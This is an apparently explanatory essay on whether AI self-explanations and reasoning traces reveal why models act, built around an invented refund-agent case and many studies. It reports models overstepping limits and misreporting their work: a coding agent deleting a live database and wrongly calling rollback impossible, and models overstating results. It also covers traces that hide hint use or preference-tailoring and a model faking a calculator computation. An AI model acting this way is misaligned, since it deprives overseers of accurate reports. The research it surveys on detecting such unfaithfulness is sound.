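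A shop that buys access to a hosted model can't choose these settings. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, and none of the 4 comparable replies matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 replies matched. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the other evidence.

The refund test compares rates, so it doesn't need exact replay. Small numerical differences only add to the randomness that the 100 runs already average out. Exact replay is more useful for checking the record. If an auditor can recompute the model's reply from the stored prompt, weights and seed, she can detect whether the scaffold logged a sentence the model never wrote.

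### Explanations for the person affected

A person whom an automated decision has harmed usually has no log to restore. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving such people a statement like this one: you were denied a loan because your income was £30,000, and with £45,000 you would have been offered one. They wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. (A language model can also write a statement like this about itself, but that is a self-explanation unless somebody tests it.)

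The engineer in the refund case tests a suspected cause, while Wachter and colleagues' method searches for an altered input x′ that produces a chosen result y′. It minimizes λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where f is the model, x is the original input and d measures the distance between the two inputs. Raising λ forces the model's output closer to y′.

Wachter and colleagues tried counterfactuals on a small network that predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-test scores. For the Black students in their examples, the smallest change that produced an average prediction included changing their race to white. This was evidence that the prediction depended on race. They warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of what the decision depends on.

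That gap lets a dishonest provider choose which explanation to give. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical lender, Bob, who tells a rejected applicant, Alice, that she would have got the loan with 10,000 euros more income and two more years of work. That is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. Bob had said he preferred explanations that change the fewest features, so by his own rule he should have given the second one.

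He could have avoided even that contradiction by announcing his rule afterwards. In another of their examples, the explanation that changes the fewest features includes gender, but choosing by a standard distance measure gives one that leaves gender out. Hinns and colleagues found that auditors could rarely detect such cherry-picking, even with full access to the procedure, because honest choices of method and settings made the explanations vary more than cherry-picking did. They recommend committing to a procedure in advance.

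Wachter and colleagues accept that many counterfactuals can be true and suggest giving people several. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, doubt that the usual counterfactuals give people enough grounds to demand that a decision be revoked. If a shop marks a customer as a fraud because it has confused her with someone else, a counterfactual about her order history will expose the mistake only if it happens to mention the incorrect entry. Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. Alice could then have asked about gender herself. The refund agent would need that limit, because unlimited questions would let a fraudster find wording that gets a refund.

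Advice on how to get a different decision in the future is less reliable than an account of a past decision. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) notes that such advice assumes the model will stay the same and that the suggested changes correspond to something a person can do. A loan applicant who spends two years raising her income may find that the lender has replaced the model.

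Many different changes could have prevented the refund. Deleting the customer's sentence would probably have done so (95%), and a cap in the refund tool would certainly have done so (100%). These percentages are not shares of blame, so they don't have to add up to 100%. Which change matters depends on whether the dispute is about the customer's duty not to lie or the manager's duty to protect the shop's money.

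### What a rerun leaves open

The 79-point difference does not show whether the network treated the sentence as a sign of authority or of routine correspondence. The engineer can learn more by testing the agent on an email with the same tone but no claim of approval. If the agent then rarely pays, tone alone is an unlikely explanation, but other explanations may still fit all the results so far. To test what the network computed, the engineer has to change its internal activations.

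The reruns also do not show what the agent will do with other emails. Suppose the supplier changes the prompt and the agent then pays in none of 300 reruns. With 95% confidence, its payment rate on that email is below about 1%. The 300 runs sample only the model's random choices on one email, so this limit does not apply when a customer writes in Portuguese, attaches a forged approval or asks for five refunds of 180 dollars.

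## Can a model be asked why it did something?

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders. When he asked about recovering the data, the agent said a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. The next month, the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, a chatbot also owned by Elon Musk. After the account was restored, Grok gave users several conflicting reasons for the suspension, including its own statements about Gaza and a technical fault. Musk wrote that Grok did not know the reason. Newer models still misreport what they have done. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI described a test in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models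 overstated their results in their write-ups.

Records can correct all of these statements. Lemkin could test the rollback, Epoch AI had the experimental results, and X could look up why it had suspended the account. Grok's answers were about X's reason for the suspension, which Grok may have had no access to. The Replit agent also wrote that it had "panicked" when it deleted the database. A log can show the deletion, but not whether anything in the network resembled panic.

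The payment company's statement also cannot confirm the refund model's claim that it believed a manager had approved the refund. To decide how much weight to give that claim, the shop's owner needs to know how models produce such claims and how often the claims are true.

### Adding 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model adds 36 and 59, using a method that estimates which internal features influence which others. They found two parallel pathways. One estimates the rough size of the sum, about 92. The other works out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the model answered 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

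Schools teach addition by carrying, and the method does give 95, but the researchers did not find it inside the model. The mismatch makes sense because the model learned to explain sums from training text in which many people describe carrying, but nobody taught it how to add inside a network. Training adjusted the weights in whatever way made the correct digits more likely, and never compared the model's explanations with the method that resulted.

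The refund agent's sentence has a similar origin. People who have paid out money by mistake often write that they thought somebody had approved it, and a model trained on their emails can easily produce that sentence. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) concludes that self-explanations are "outputs like any other" and lack the special standing people expect. This is a sensible starting point, but it concerns where self-explanations come from, and a model can explain itself correctly without examining its own computation. The story about carrying, for example, would be right for a model that did carry.

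Asking a model for a reason can also change its decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that models answer differently when they are also asked for an explanation. If the shop starts requiring the agent to give a reason with every refund, the agent may decide refunds differently, so the shop should test it with that instruction in place.

### What carries over within a conversation

When a model is asked about its answer in the same conversation, it can use intermediate results from the computation that produced the answer, as well as the text. A popular, stronger version of this argument holds that the model has only the text, which is wrong in this case. As the network processes each token, every layer computes numbers called keys and values, which the software caches for attention to use later. When the refund model writes its explanation, attention can read the intermediate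 results from when the network processed the customer's sentence and when it generated the tool call. If the software has deleted the cache, running the same tokens again restores the same numbers, apart from rounding, because in these models nothing computed for a token depends on later tokens.

So the information may be there. But the model gave its explanation about carrying in the same conversation as the sum, which shows that a model can have access to earlier results and still write something else. The design also limits what later tokens can use, because each layer reads only what reached the same layer for earlier tokens. Only the last few layers can now read what the network worked out near the end of a forward pass at 14:02, and little computation is left at that point to turn it into a report.

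How the owner asks also affects what carries over. If she opens a new conversation the next day and pastes in part of the log, the network computes new activations from a different prompt. If the supplier has replaced the model, she is asking one network to explain what another one did. She should ask within the original conversation, using the same model version, or at least record that she did not.

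### Stockings and photographs

People also explain their choices with reasons that did not influence them. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row. 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the experimenters suggested it.

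Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour using common beliefs about what influences people. Part of their evidence was that outsiders who only read a description of an experiment tended to give the same explanations as its participants. If outsiders can reach the same explanations by guessing, the participants' reports probably contain no inside knowledge.

In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs and asked the participant to explain a choice they had not made. Participants missed about three quarters of the swaps, a failure psychologists call choice blindness. When they missed a swap, they usually explained the choice without difficulty, and some praised details, such as earrings, that appeared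 only on the face they had rejected.

The shop's owner wants to know whether this explanation is right, so it doesn't help her that a model's explanations may be no worse than a person's. The designs of the experiments are more useful to her. In each one, the experimenter sets up a cause that the participant doesn't know about, then checks whether the participant's explanation mentions it. Researchers have since tried versions of all these designs on language models.

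### Asking for the smallest change

If a model writes that it would have refused the refund had the email not mentioned a manager, anyone can test the claim by deleting that sentence from the email and rerunning the system. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on tasks with few enough possible inputs to try them all. In one task, a model judged from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The 80 ages and 24 levels of education made 1,920 combinations, so the researchers could ask about each one and find exactly where the model's answer switched. They then asked the model to alter a person's details so that its own answer would change, and submitted the altered details in a new conversation to check whether it did.

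On the income task, 97% of these alterations worked, but many went much too far. A similar task asked OpenAI's o3 to turn a cheaper house into one it would price above $1.5 million, and in 46% of cases it chose the largest house available, with the most rooms and floors. Such a large change reveals little about why the model priced the original house lower. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the success rate on the income task fell to 36%, because the models now usually changed too little. Across all three tasks, the models found the smallest change about 15% of the time.

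Mayne and colleagues tested other explanations for the failures. A model's answers do waver near the point where they switch, but when the researchers reworded the income task 50 times for one model, 91% of its failures stayed failures under every wording. The arithmetic was not too hard either, since o3 made no mistakes when tested separately on measuring distances between cases. The researchers also read 30 reasoning traces from another model and found that it never tried to predict its own answer, but wrote as if the question were about some other system. Explicitly telling it to predict its own behavior raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. They suggest that models fail because training does not reward them for predicting what they would do in another conversation.

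A later study, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), had more encouraging results. It tested whether ten open models, with 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, could edit a text so as to reverse their own verdict on it. The texts were film reviews and pairs of sentences, for which the models judged whether one sentence followed from the other. Larger models succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success and a rise of about 12 percentage points in the success rate for each doubling in size. The edits stayed close to the original text.

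The difference in tasks may explain why larger models did better in this study, while the 2025 one found no clear relation with general ability. Replacing "terrible" with "great" in a film review would reverse almost any reader's verdict, so a model can succeed at that task by understanding reviews. The age at which a model starts guessing that a graduate earns over $50,000 is specific to that model, so it can't be worked out from general knowledge. The refund agent's threshold for believing a customer is probably more like the age threshold in the income task.

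Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to name the decisive words before editing. The edits then more closely matched the words that human annotators had marked, but reversed the models' own verdicts less often. Choosing this prompt because its explanations read better would therefore mean getting worse explanations.

### What models leave out

A model can also name true influences and omit others. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) gave eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families descriptions of 100 invented clients, each with 18 facts such as age, savings and goals. Each model chose one of 13 financial advisers for each client and named three facts as the biggest influences on its choice. The researchers then changed one fact at a time, ran each changed version three times and counted how often the choice changed. In 58% of responses,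 at least one unnamed fact had more effect than the weakest of the three named facts.

That figure overstates the problem because it compares the strongest of 15 unnamed facts with the weakest of three named ones. Each score also rests on only three runs, so chance will sometimes raise one of the 15. Across all the clients, the facts that models named often also tended to matter most, with a correlation of 0.90. More reasoning reduced omissions on a second measure, which kept one fact, blanked out the other 17 and checked whether the choice stayed the same. On that measure, GPT-5.4 omitted a fact stronger than one it had named in 76% of responses without reasoning and in 40% at its highest reasoning setting.

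In a second task, the models rated how risky a prompt was. Their explanations mentioned attempts to get around a model's safety rules more often than any other risk, but requests for harmful or illegal help affected their ratings more. Someone who read only the explanations would misjudge what the monitor reacts to. The omission rate was lower in this task, at 26%, but each prompt contained only three or four risks, so there was little to omit.

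These lists therefore give a decent idea of what usually matters, but they are unreliable for finding what was left out in a particular case, which is typically what a discrimination complaint is about. For example, a client who suspects that her age decided which adviser she got learns little from a list of three facts that doesn't mention age.

Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, devised a test that doesn't require a list of suspected factors. A model answers a question and explains its answer. It then reads the explanation, writes other inputs that the explanation could also fit, and answers those. If the answers differ a lot, the explanation has left out something that matters. Suppose the refund agent's explanation is that the customer reported a manager's approval. The model might write other emails that report a manager's approval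 and ask for 50, 900 and 20,000 dollars. If it pays the first two and refuses the third, the amount matters and the explanation leaves it out.

Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations generally failed this test and that larger or more accurate models did hardly any better. They also proved that if a model's answer can vary under a given explanation, the explanation may be sufficient for one range of inputs and insufficient for another. For example, the refund agent's explanation may leave out nothing important if no customer of the shop can ask for more than 1,000 dollars.

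Other self-reports change when they should stay the same. In Szeider's experiment, four models rated their distress lower after using a useless tool that was presented as offering relief. Further runs showed that most of the effect came from the tool's description. With that description and a neutral reply from the tool, the ratings fell by 1.29 points out of seven, about as much as with the full version. In two of the four models, the effect persisted despite an explicit instruction to ignore such language and report only on the task. Szeider acknowledges that the ratings may accurately reflect some internal state that the wording changed. Even then, an engineer could not use them to judge whether the task was going well.

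### Explanations that help predict behaviour

The best evidence for self-explanations comes from testing whether they help predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from data on health, business and ethics. For example, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its judgement. A second model was given the case and the answer, and predicted how the first would judge a similar patient who differed in one or two details. It predicted this once without the explanation and once with it.

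Explanations from every model helped. They raised the accuracy of the predictions by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model that wrote them. Since a predictor that is already right most of the time has little room to improve, the study also reports the gain as a share of the possible improvement, where A is the predictor's accuracy:

(A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

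If accuracy rose from 75% to 84% (invented figures), the gain would be 0.09 out of a possible 0.25, or 36%. The models in the study had gains of between 11% and 37%.

Mayne and colleagues also addressed Nisbett and Wilson's question about outsiders by having other models that had given the same answer to the same case write the explanation. The model's own explanations consistently helped more, even when the outsider was the stronger model. This counts against the view that self-explanations contain only common sense about the task, but it doesn't show that the model inspected its earlier computation. The same weights produce both the judgement and the explanation, so a tendency to give great importance to age may appear in both without any such inspection.

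*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that both humans and language models predicted a model's answers to follow-up questions better when they had its explanation. The size of the improvement depended on how the researchers had built the questions.

Some explanations are misleading. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, all five predicting models made a wrong prediction after about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on which model gave them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car drive on and explained that it followed a principle of not intervening actively. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it made the car swerve. The stated principle applied equally to both versions, so something else seems to have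 determined the choice. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could explain this example, but hardly all the others.

Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that explanations can also make errors harder to notice. They cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. An explanation might therefore help the owner predict what the agent will do with the next email but make her less likely to notice that it handled the last one badly.

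### One explanation under five tests

The findings of these studies could all be true of a single sentence, although the studies seem to disagree, partly because of their titles. Suppose the refund agent writes, "I paid because the customer said a manager had approved." The outcomes below are invented.

| Question | Possible outcome |
|---|---|
| Does the sentence help someone predict what the agent will do with other emails? | Yes. It suggests that the agent refuses large refunds when nobody mentions approval, and it does. |
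| Does anything the sentence leaves out matter as much? | Yes. The agent also pays more readily when the email quotes an order number. |
| Does the agent treat all the emails that fit the sentence alike? | No. It refuses 20,000 dollars. |
| Can the agent give the smallest change that would have made it refuse? | No. It suggests changing "has approved" to "will approve", and then pays anyway. |
| Does its account stay the same when only irrelevant wording changes? | No. It reports more confidence after the supplier renames the refund tool "verified refund". |

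An explanation passes the prediction test if it improves prediction by any amount, so an incomplete explanation can pass. The other tests penalise gaps or instability, so a useful explanation can fail them. Which test matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer deciding which emails to try next benefits from any improvement in prediction. A regulator asking whether the agent considers a customer's nationality needs to know that the explanation omits nothing important, which a ten-point gain in prediction can't show.

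All five tests look only at behaviour, and even that is not straightforward to test. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that when researchers delete the words cited in an explanation, a model may still give the same answer from general knowledge, or may refuse to answer because the damaged text looks odd. They propose treating self-explanations as arguments for people to examine, and think stronger safeguards are also needed in high-stakes work without human oversight. The owner can therefore use the agent's sentence as a lead. It gives the customer's claim as the cause, and the 79-point difference in the rerun test supports this. If the agent had instead cited the customer's long order history, she could have tested that in the same way and perhaps found no effect.

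### Planting a concept

To find out whether a model's self-report depends on its internal activations, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the report changes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of Anthropic's Claude models, did this by injecting concepts. For the concept "bread", for example, the study recorded the model's activations on a request to write about bread and subtracted the average activations for other words. It then added the resulting list of numbers to the model's activations while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

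At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with no injection, the publicly released versions of Claude never reported one. The model reported the injection before writing anything that could have revealed the concept, and the same injections did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. The study warns that other details in a successful answer, such as a remark that the thought felt intense, may be invented.

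Another of its experiments resembles choice blindness. The researchers asked a model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, then wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When they asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If they had inserted the concept of bread into the model's activations before that answer, the model more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for having thought of it. Inserting the concept after the answer had no comparable effect.

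So the model's judgment about whether the word was intended did draw on its earlier internal state, but the reason it gave in the same reply was made up. This matters for assigning blame. If a model says "I meant to pay, because a manager had approved", the claim that it meant to pay could be based on the network's earlier state, while the claim about the manager could be based only on common sense about shops.

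Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested the cache more directly in an open model with 32 billion parameters. They planted a concept while the network processed the first exchange of a conversation, removed it, and only then asked whether the model detected one. The first exchange was a fixed text, so the model could not infer the concept from its own words, and any detection had to come from the cache. With a plain prompt, planting the concept raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document on how the cache can carry such information, planting the concept raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

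Activations in the later middle layers contained a clear signal in both cases, but the last layers weakened it. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent. The wording of the question has a large but inconsistent effect. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the same document cut accuracy from 75% to 38%.

Training also affects what models report. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates with no false alarms across varied prompts. They concluded that the ability comes largely from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report that weakening one model's tendency to refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, though its false alarm rate also rose, to 7.3%.

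Other researchers doubt that this is introspection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) shows that in small models an injection can push every answer towards "yes", even on whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw almost no such shift on plain factual questions, but a shift of up to 26 points on questions that people often get wrong. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that models which detect injections cannot reliably distinguish them from matching changes to their input text. These models may detect an anomaly without identifying it as internal. By contrast, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have information about their own behaviour that an outside observer could not infer, although success on one task does not readily carry over to another.

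The injection experiments give good evidence that some self-reports depend on internal states. They give much less evidence about the refund agent, because noticing one strong, artificial concept in a fifth of trials doesn't show that a model can report which of many ordinary influences led to a payment. A closer test would be to weaken the supposed representation of authority before the agent decides, and see whether the agent stops writing that it believed a manager had approved.

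### Training models to name what influenced them

If ordinary training never compares a model's explanations with its behaviour, developers can add a stage that does. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, using two open models with 8 billion parameters each. In an example based on their data, a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and concludes that Jordan wanted to help. When "secretly" is inserted, the model concludes that Jordan wanted to take the credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention "secretly" because it changed the model's conclusion. If the word had made no difference, the explanation should leave it out.

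Researchers first trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The correlation between the models' replies and the truth rose from about zero to 0.54 in Llama 3.1-8B, and from 0.11 to 0.55 in Qwen3-8B. But although the models had learned to detect the influence when asked, they still failed to mention the influential words in free explanations, and often wrote that the word did not affect the decision.

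In a second experiment, the models wrote free-form explanations and received a reward whenever mention and influence agreed. This training raised the correlation between the two from near zero to 0.54 in Llama and 0.40 in Qwen. When the inserted text was a hint, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the paper reports correlations of 0.66 and 0.61. It reports the same two figures for the yes-or-no training with hints, which may be a mistake, so the results for single words are safer to rely on.

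The habit carried over to sets of questions the models had not trained on, but it carried over poorly to other kinds of influence. Llama, trained only on inserted words, reached a correlation of 0.18 on hints. Qwen showed no such transfer, and neither did models trained on hints and tested on inserted words.

Part of the improvement may also not be real. Cheah and colleagues determined which insertions mattered using the models as they were before training, and did not repeat this afterwards. Training may have shifted a model's decisions towards those old labels, which would raise the score without making the explanations more honest. The explanations also became shorter, particularly where the model mentioned no influence, so they give readers less context that might reveal a mistake.

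*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) aims to train models to describe their internal representations and mechanisms. Its hypothesis is that a model can use access to its own internals that other models lack. But such training needs correct descriptions, and for internal mechanisms those have to come from interpretability research, so the model would also learn any mistakes in that research.

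Training on behaviour similarly depends on whoever designs it. If the supplier trained the refund agent with inserted claims of approval, the agent might learn to admit when such a claim had influenced its decision but still never report the influence of the customer's name or nationality. The supplier should keep the list of insertions with its training records so that an auditor can see which influences the agent was trained to report.

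## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Many models write out some reasoning, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer or act. The refund agent's trace, also invented for this example, might have read: "The customer reports a manager's approval. The policy allows refunds above 200 dollars with approval. I will pay 900 dollars." This text existed before the payment and could have affected it, unlike an explanation that the owner asks for afterwards.

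An auditor can confirm from a log kept outside the scaffold that the model produced the trace before it called the refund tool, and that the trace was part of the input from which the network computed the call. The claim that the trace states the real reasons for the payment is a hypothesis, and it needs testing like any other claim about what happened inside the network.

The recorded part is useful even if the hypothesis fails. If the trace mentions the 200-dollar limit, the owner can largely rule out that the agent overlooked it. Kirgis and colleagues add that an agent's intent often appears in its reasoning before it appears in any outside action, which may leave time to stop the action. Engineers can also edit a trace and have the model continue from there. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting traces short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing, as Young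 recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). How much the final answer depended on the trace varied greatly by task.

Auditors and users may never see the trace, however. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary instead, according to Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. The model did not read that summary before it acted, so a shop that stores only the summary has no record of the text that preceded the payment. The summary may also omit an important line. The log should therefore state whether it holds the trace or a summary.

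### The hint experiment

To test whether traces state the real reasons, researchers plant a cause that they know about and check whether the trace mentions it. Young first gave 12 models with public weights 498 multiple-choice questions and stored their answers. Each model then got the same questions again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. Young kept only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and counted how many of those traces acknowledged the hint:

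acknowledgement rate = (switched and acknowledged the hint) / (switched)

The shop could do the same with its reruns. Suppose 23 of the 83 traces that ended in payment never mention a manager (an invented figure). By the rerun test, at most about 4 of the 83 payments would have happened without the customer's sentence. So in at least about 19 of those 23 runs, the sentence led to the payment but the trace doesn't mention it, though nobody could tell which runs these were.

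The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 rearranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often went on to pick that position when it was wrong, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their written reasoning, the models never mentioned the position and argued in detail for the wrong answers. Both models are long out of date and were not trained to reason at length before answering.

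In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested two models that did have such training, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had changed its answer about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Traces that left out a hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not evidence that the reasoning includes everything that influenced the answer.

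A year later, Young found higher rates, with 69.7% overall across all 10,276 switched answers. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size hardly predicted its rate. But DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young's hints were more explicit, the two studies judged the traces differently, and the hosted model may have changed between them.

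The judging method matters a great deal. Young scored the same traces in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether, according to the trace, the answer relied on the hint. In the second, software accepted any trace that contained a telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and three other models judged the rest.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by phrases first |
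|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The answer appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the highest rate in one column and the second lowest in the other. This is probably because nearly all these traces mention the professor, but only about half present the professor's opinion as something the answer depends on. The customer's sentence about the manager is a similar appeal to authority, so the refund agent's trace could well repeat it in passing and then give the customer's long wait as the reason to pay.

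Whether a model mentions a hint also seems to depend on whether the hint is helpful or harmful. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Even when a model acknowledges a hint in its trace, it may not mention it in its answer. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces in Young's study mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. A shop that kept only its agent's emails to customers, and not the traces, would therefore lose most of these acknowledgements.

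### Hints that arrive through a tool

An agent often gets the decisive information from a tool call, for instance when the scaffold fetches a customer's email. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the trace changes when information appears there. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and a cue to the user's leaning. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. It was either a plain summary, such as "the user is conservative", or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the leaning.

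To count, a trace had to record a decision to fit the answer to the user's preference; a mention alone was not enough. In all 15 models, answers that followed the cue came with such a record less often when the cue came from a tool result than when it came from the user's message. Among these answers, such records were also less common when the model had to infer the cue. The difference in rates between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B, though OLMo seldom followed cues from tools. Across all cases with a cue, models fit the answer to the preference without recording that decision 3 to 21 percentage points more often when the cue came from a tool result.

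The models could read the cues. When Gema and colleagues asked 11 of them directly which way the material pointed, every one was right more than 80% of the time. Instructing the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed the gap between the two channels in seven models and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models more often failed to mention the user's message. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

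This test is the closest published match to the refund agent's situation, although nobody has run it on false claims of approval and the researchers' software wrote the tool calls in advance. If the scaffold passes the email to the model as a tool result, the owner has less reason to expect the trace to show how the email affected the model.

### What an omission proves

A trace that omits a hint the model used is incomplete, but some researchers think calling it unfaithful goes too far. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability*, point out that any short text about a computation spread across a whole network has to leave things out. In their experiments, many traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half in some models. When allowed to generate more text, the models mentioned the hints far more often, up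 to 90% of the time in some settings.

They also found that a hint can act through the trace without appearing in it. Suppose the customer's claim leads the refund agent to write "this looks like a routine refund", and that line leads it to pay. If an engineer deleted the line, the agent might refuse. The line would be a real cause of the payment, even though the trace doesn't show what caused the line.

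Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, and they separate failures by how much a reader can still learn from the trace. A trace that argues for an answer the model took from a hint is actively misleading. In a second kind of failure, the model makes a mistake and corrects it without saying so. In their example, a model works out the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12. It writes that the third side is 16, then adds 13, the correct length, and gets 30. Anyone who followed the written steps would get 33, so part of the work must have happened outside the text. The answer is right, and a careful reader can spot the inconsistency without access to the model. In a third kind, the trace is coherent but leaves out a shortcut the model used. Such a trace is incomplete but may not be false, and only examining the network's internals can reveal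 the omission.

Many researchers nonetheless rely on traces as if they were complete. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought, and 217 treated traces as an account of a model's internal reasoning. Among papers on medicine, 14 of 35 did.

### A square root and two cosines

Anthropic's researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation while it wrote out its reasoning, using the same method they had used to trace how it does addition. They compared three cases. In the first, the model needed the square root of 0.64. Its written reasoning gave 0.8, and its internal pathways included computing the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, so the written reasoning matched the computation.

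In the second case, the model needed the cosine of 23423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation, only what looked like a guess.

In the third case the model again needed the cosine of 23423, which it then had to multiply by 5, but this time the user mentioned having worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model worked backwards. It combined the user's 4 with the coming multiplication by 5 and arrived at 0.8, because 0.8 times 5 is 4. It then wrote 0.8 as though it had computed the cosine. (The true value is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, which would make the product nearly 3.8.)

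In the written reasoning, the 0.8 from the square root and the 0.8 from the user's suggestion look equally good. The researchers distinguished them with two experiments. When they suppressed the internal features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5" in the third case, the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the number the user suggested, the trace with the cosine ended at the new number, while the trace with the square root still reached the right result despite some second-guessing.

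The second check is a rerun test, which needs no access to the network. The shop could use it too, by changing the approved amount in the customer's email from 900 dollars to 400 and checking whether the agent's account of the goods' value also changes.

The researchers cautioned that their method misses part of what a network computes, so the apparent guess may have involved some calculation they couldn't see, such as a preference for digits that are common in cosines. They also acknowledged that the example was somewhat artificial and that they had a clear idea beforehand of what they would find, which an auditor usually doesn't. They could not explain why the model attended to the user's answer, which would be the central question in a dispute over the refund.

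### When the steps have to be written down

In the cosine cases, the model could not do the calculation at all. It can do some other tasks only by writing out intermediate steps, and for those tasks the trace is more plausible as evidence of how it reached its answer. A network has a fixed number of layers, so a single forward pass can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence. The last layers can't send their results directly back to the first layers, so the results have to be written as a token, which the next forward pass processes starting from the first layer.

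*Ceiling of a Task* (Fan and Xiao, 2026) studies problems in which each step depends on the result of the one before, such as giving the order of five cards after 200 shuffles. It proves that if the content of the written reasoning is replaced with filler or a repetition of the question, any transformer's accuracy falls to a ceiling set by the task, which is chance for the most sequential tasks. In the paper's experiments, small transformers trained on such problems solved them at every length tested with their written steps but performed at chance without them, as the proofs predict.

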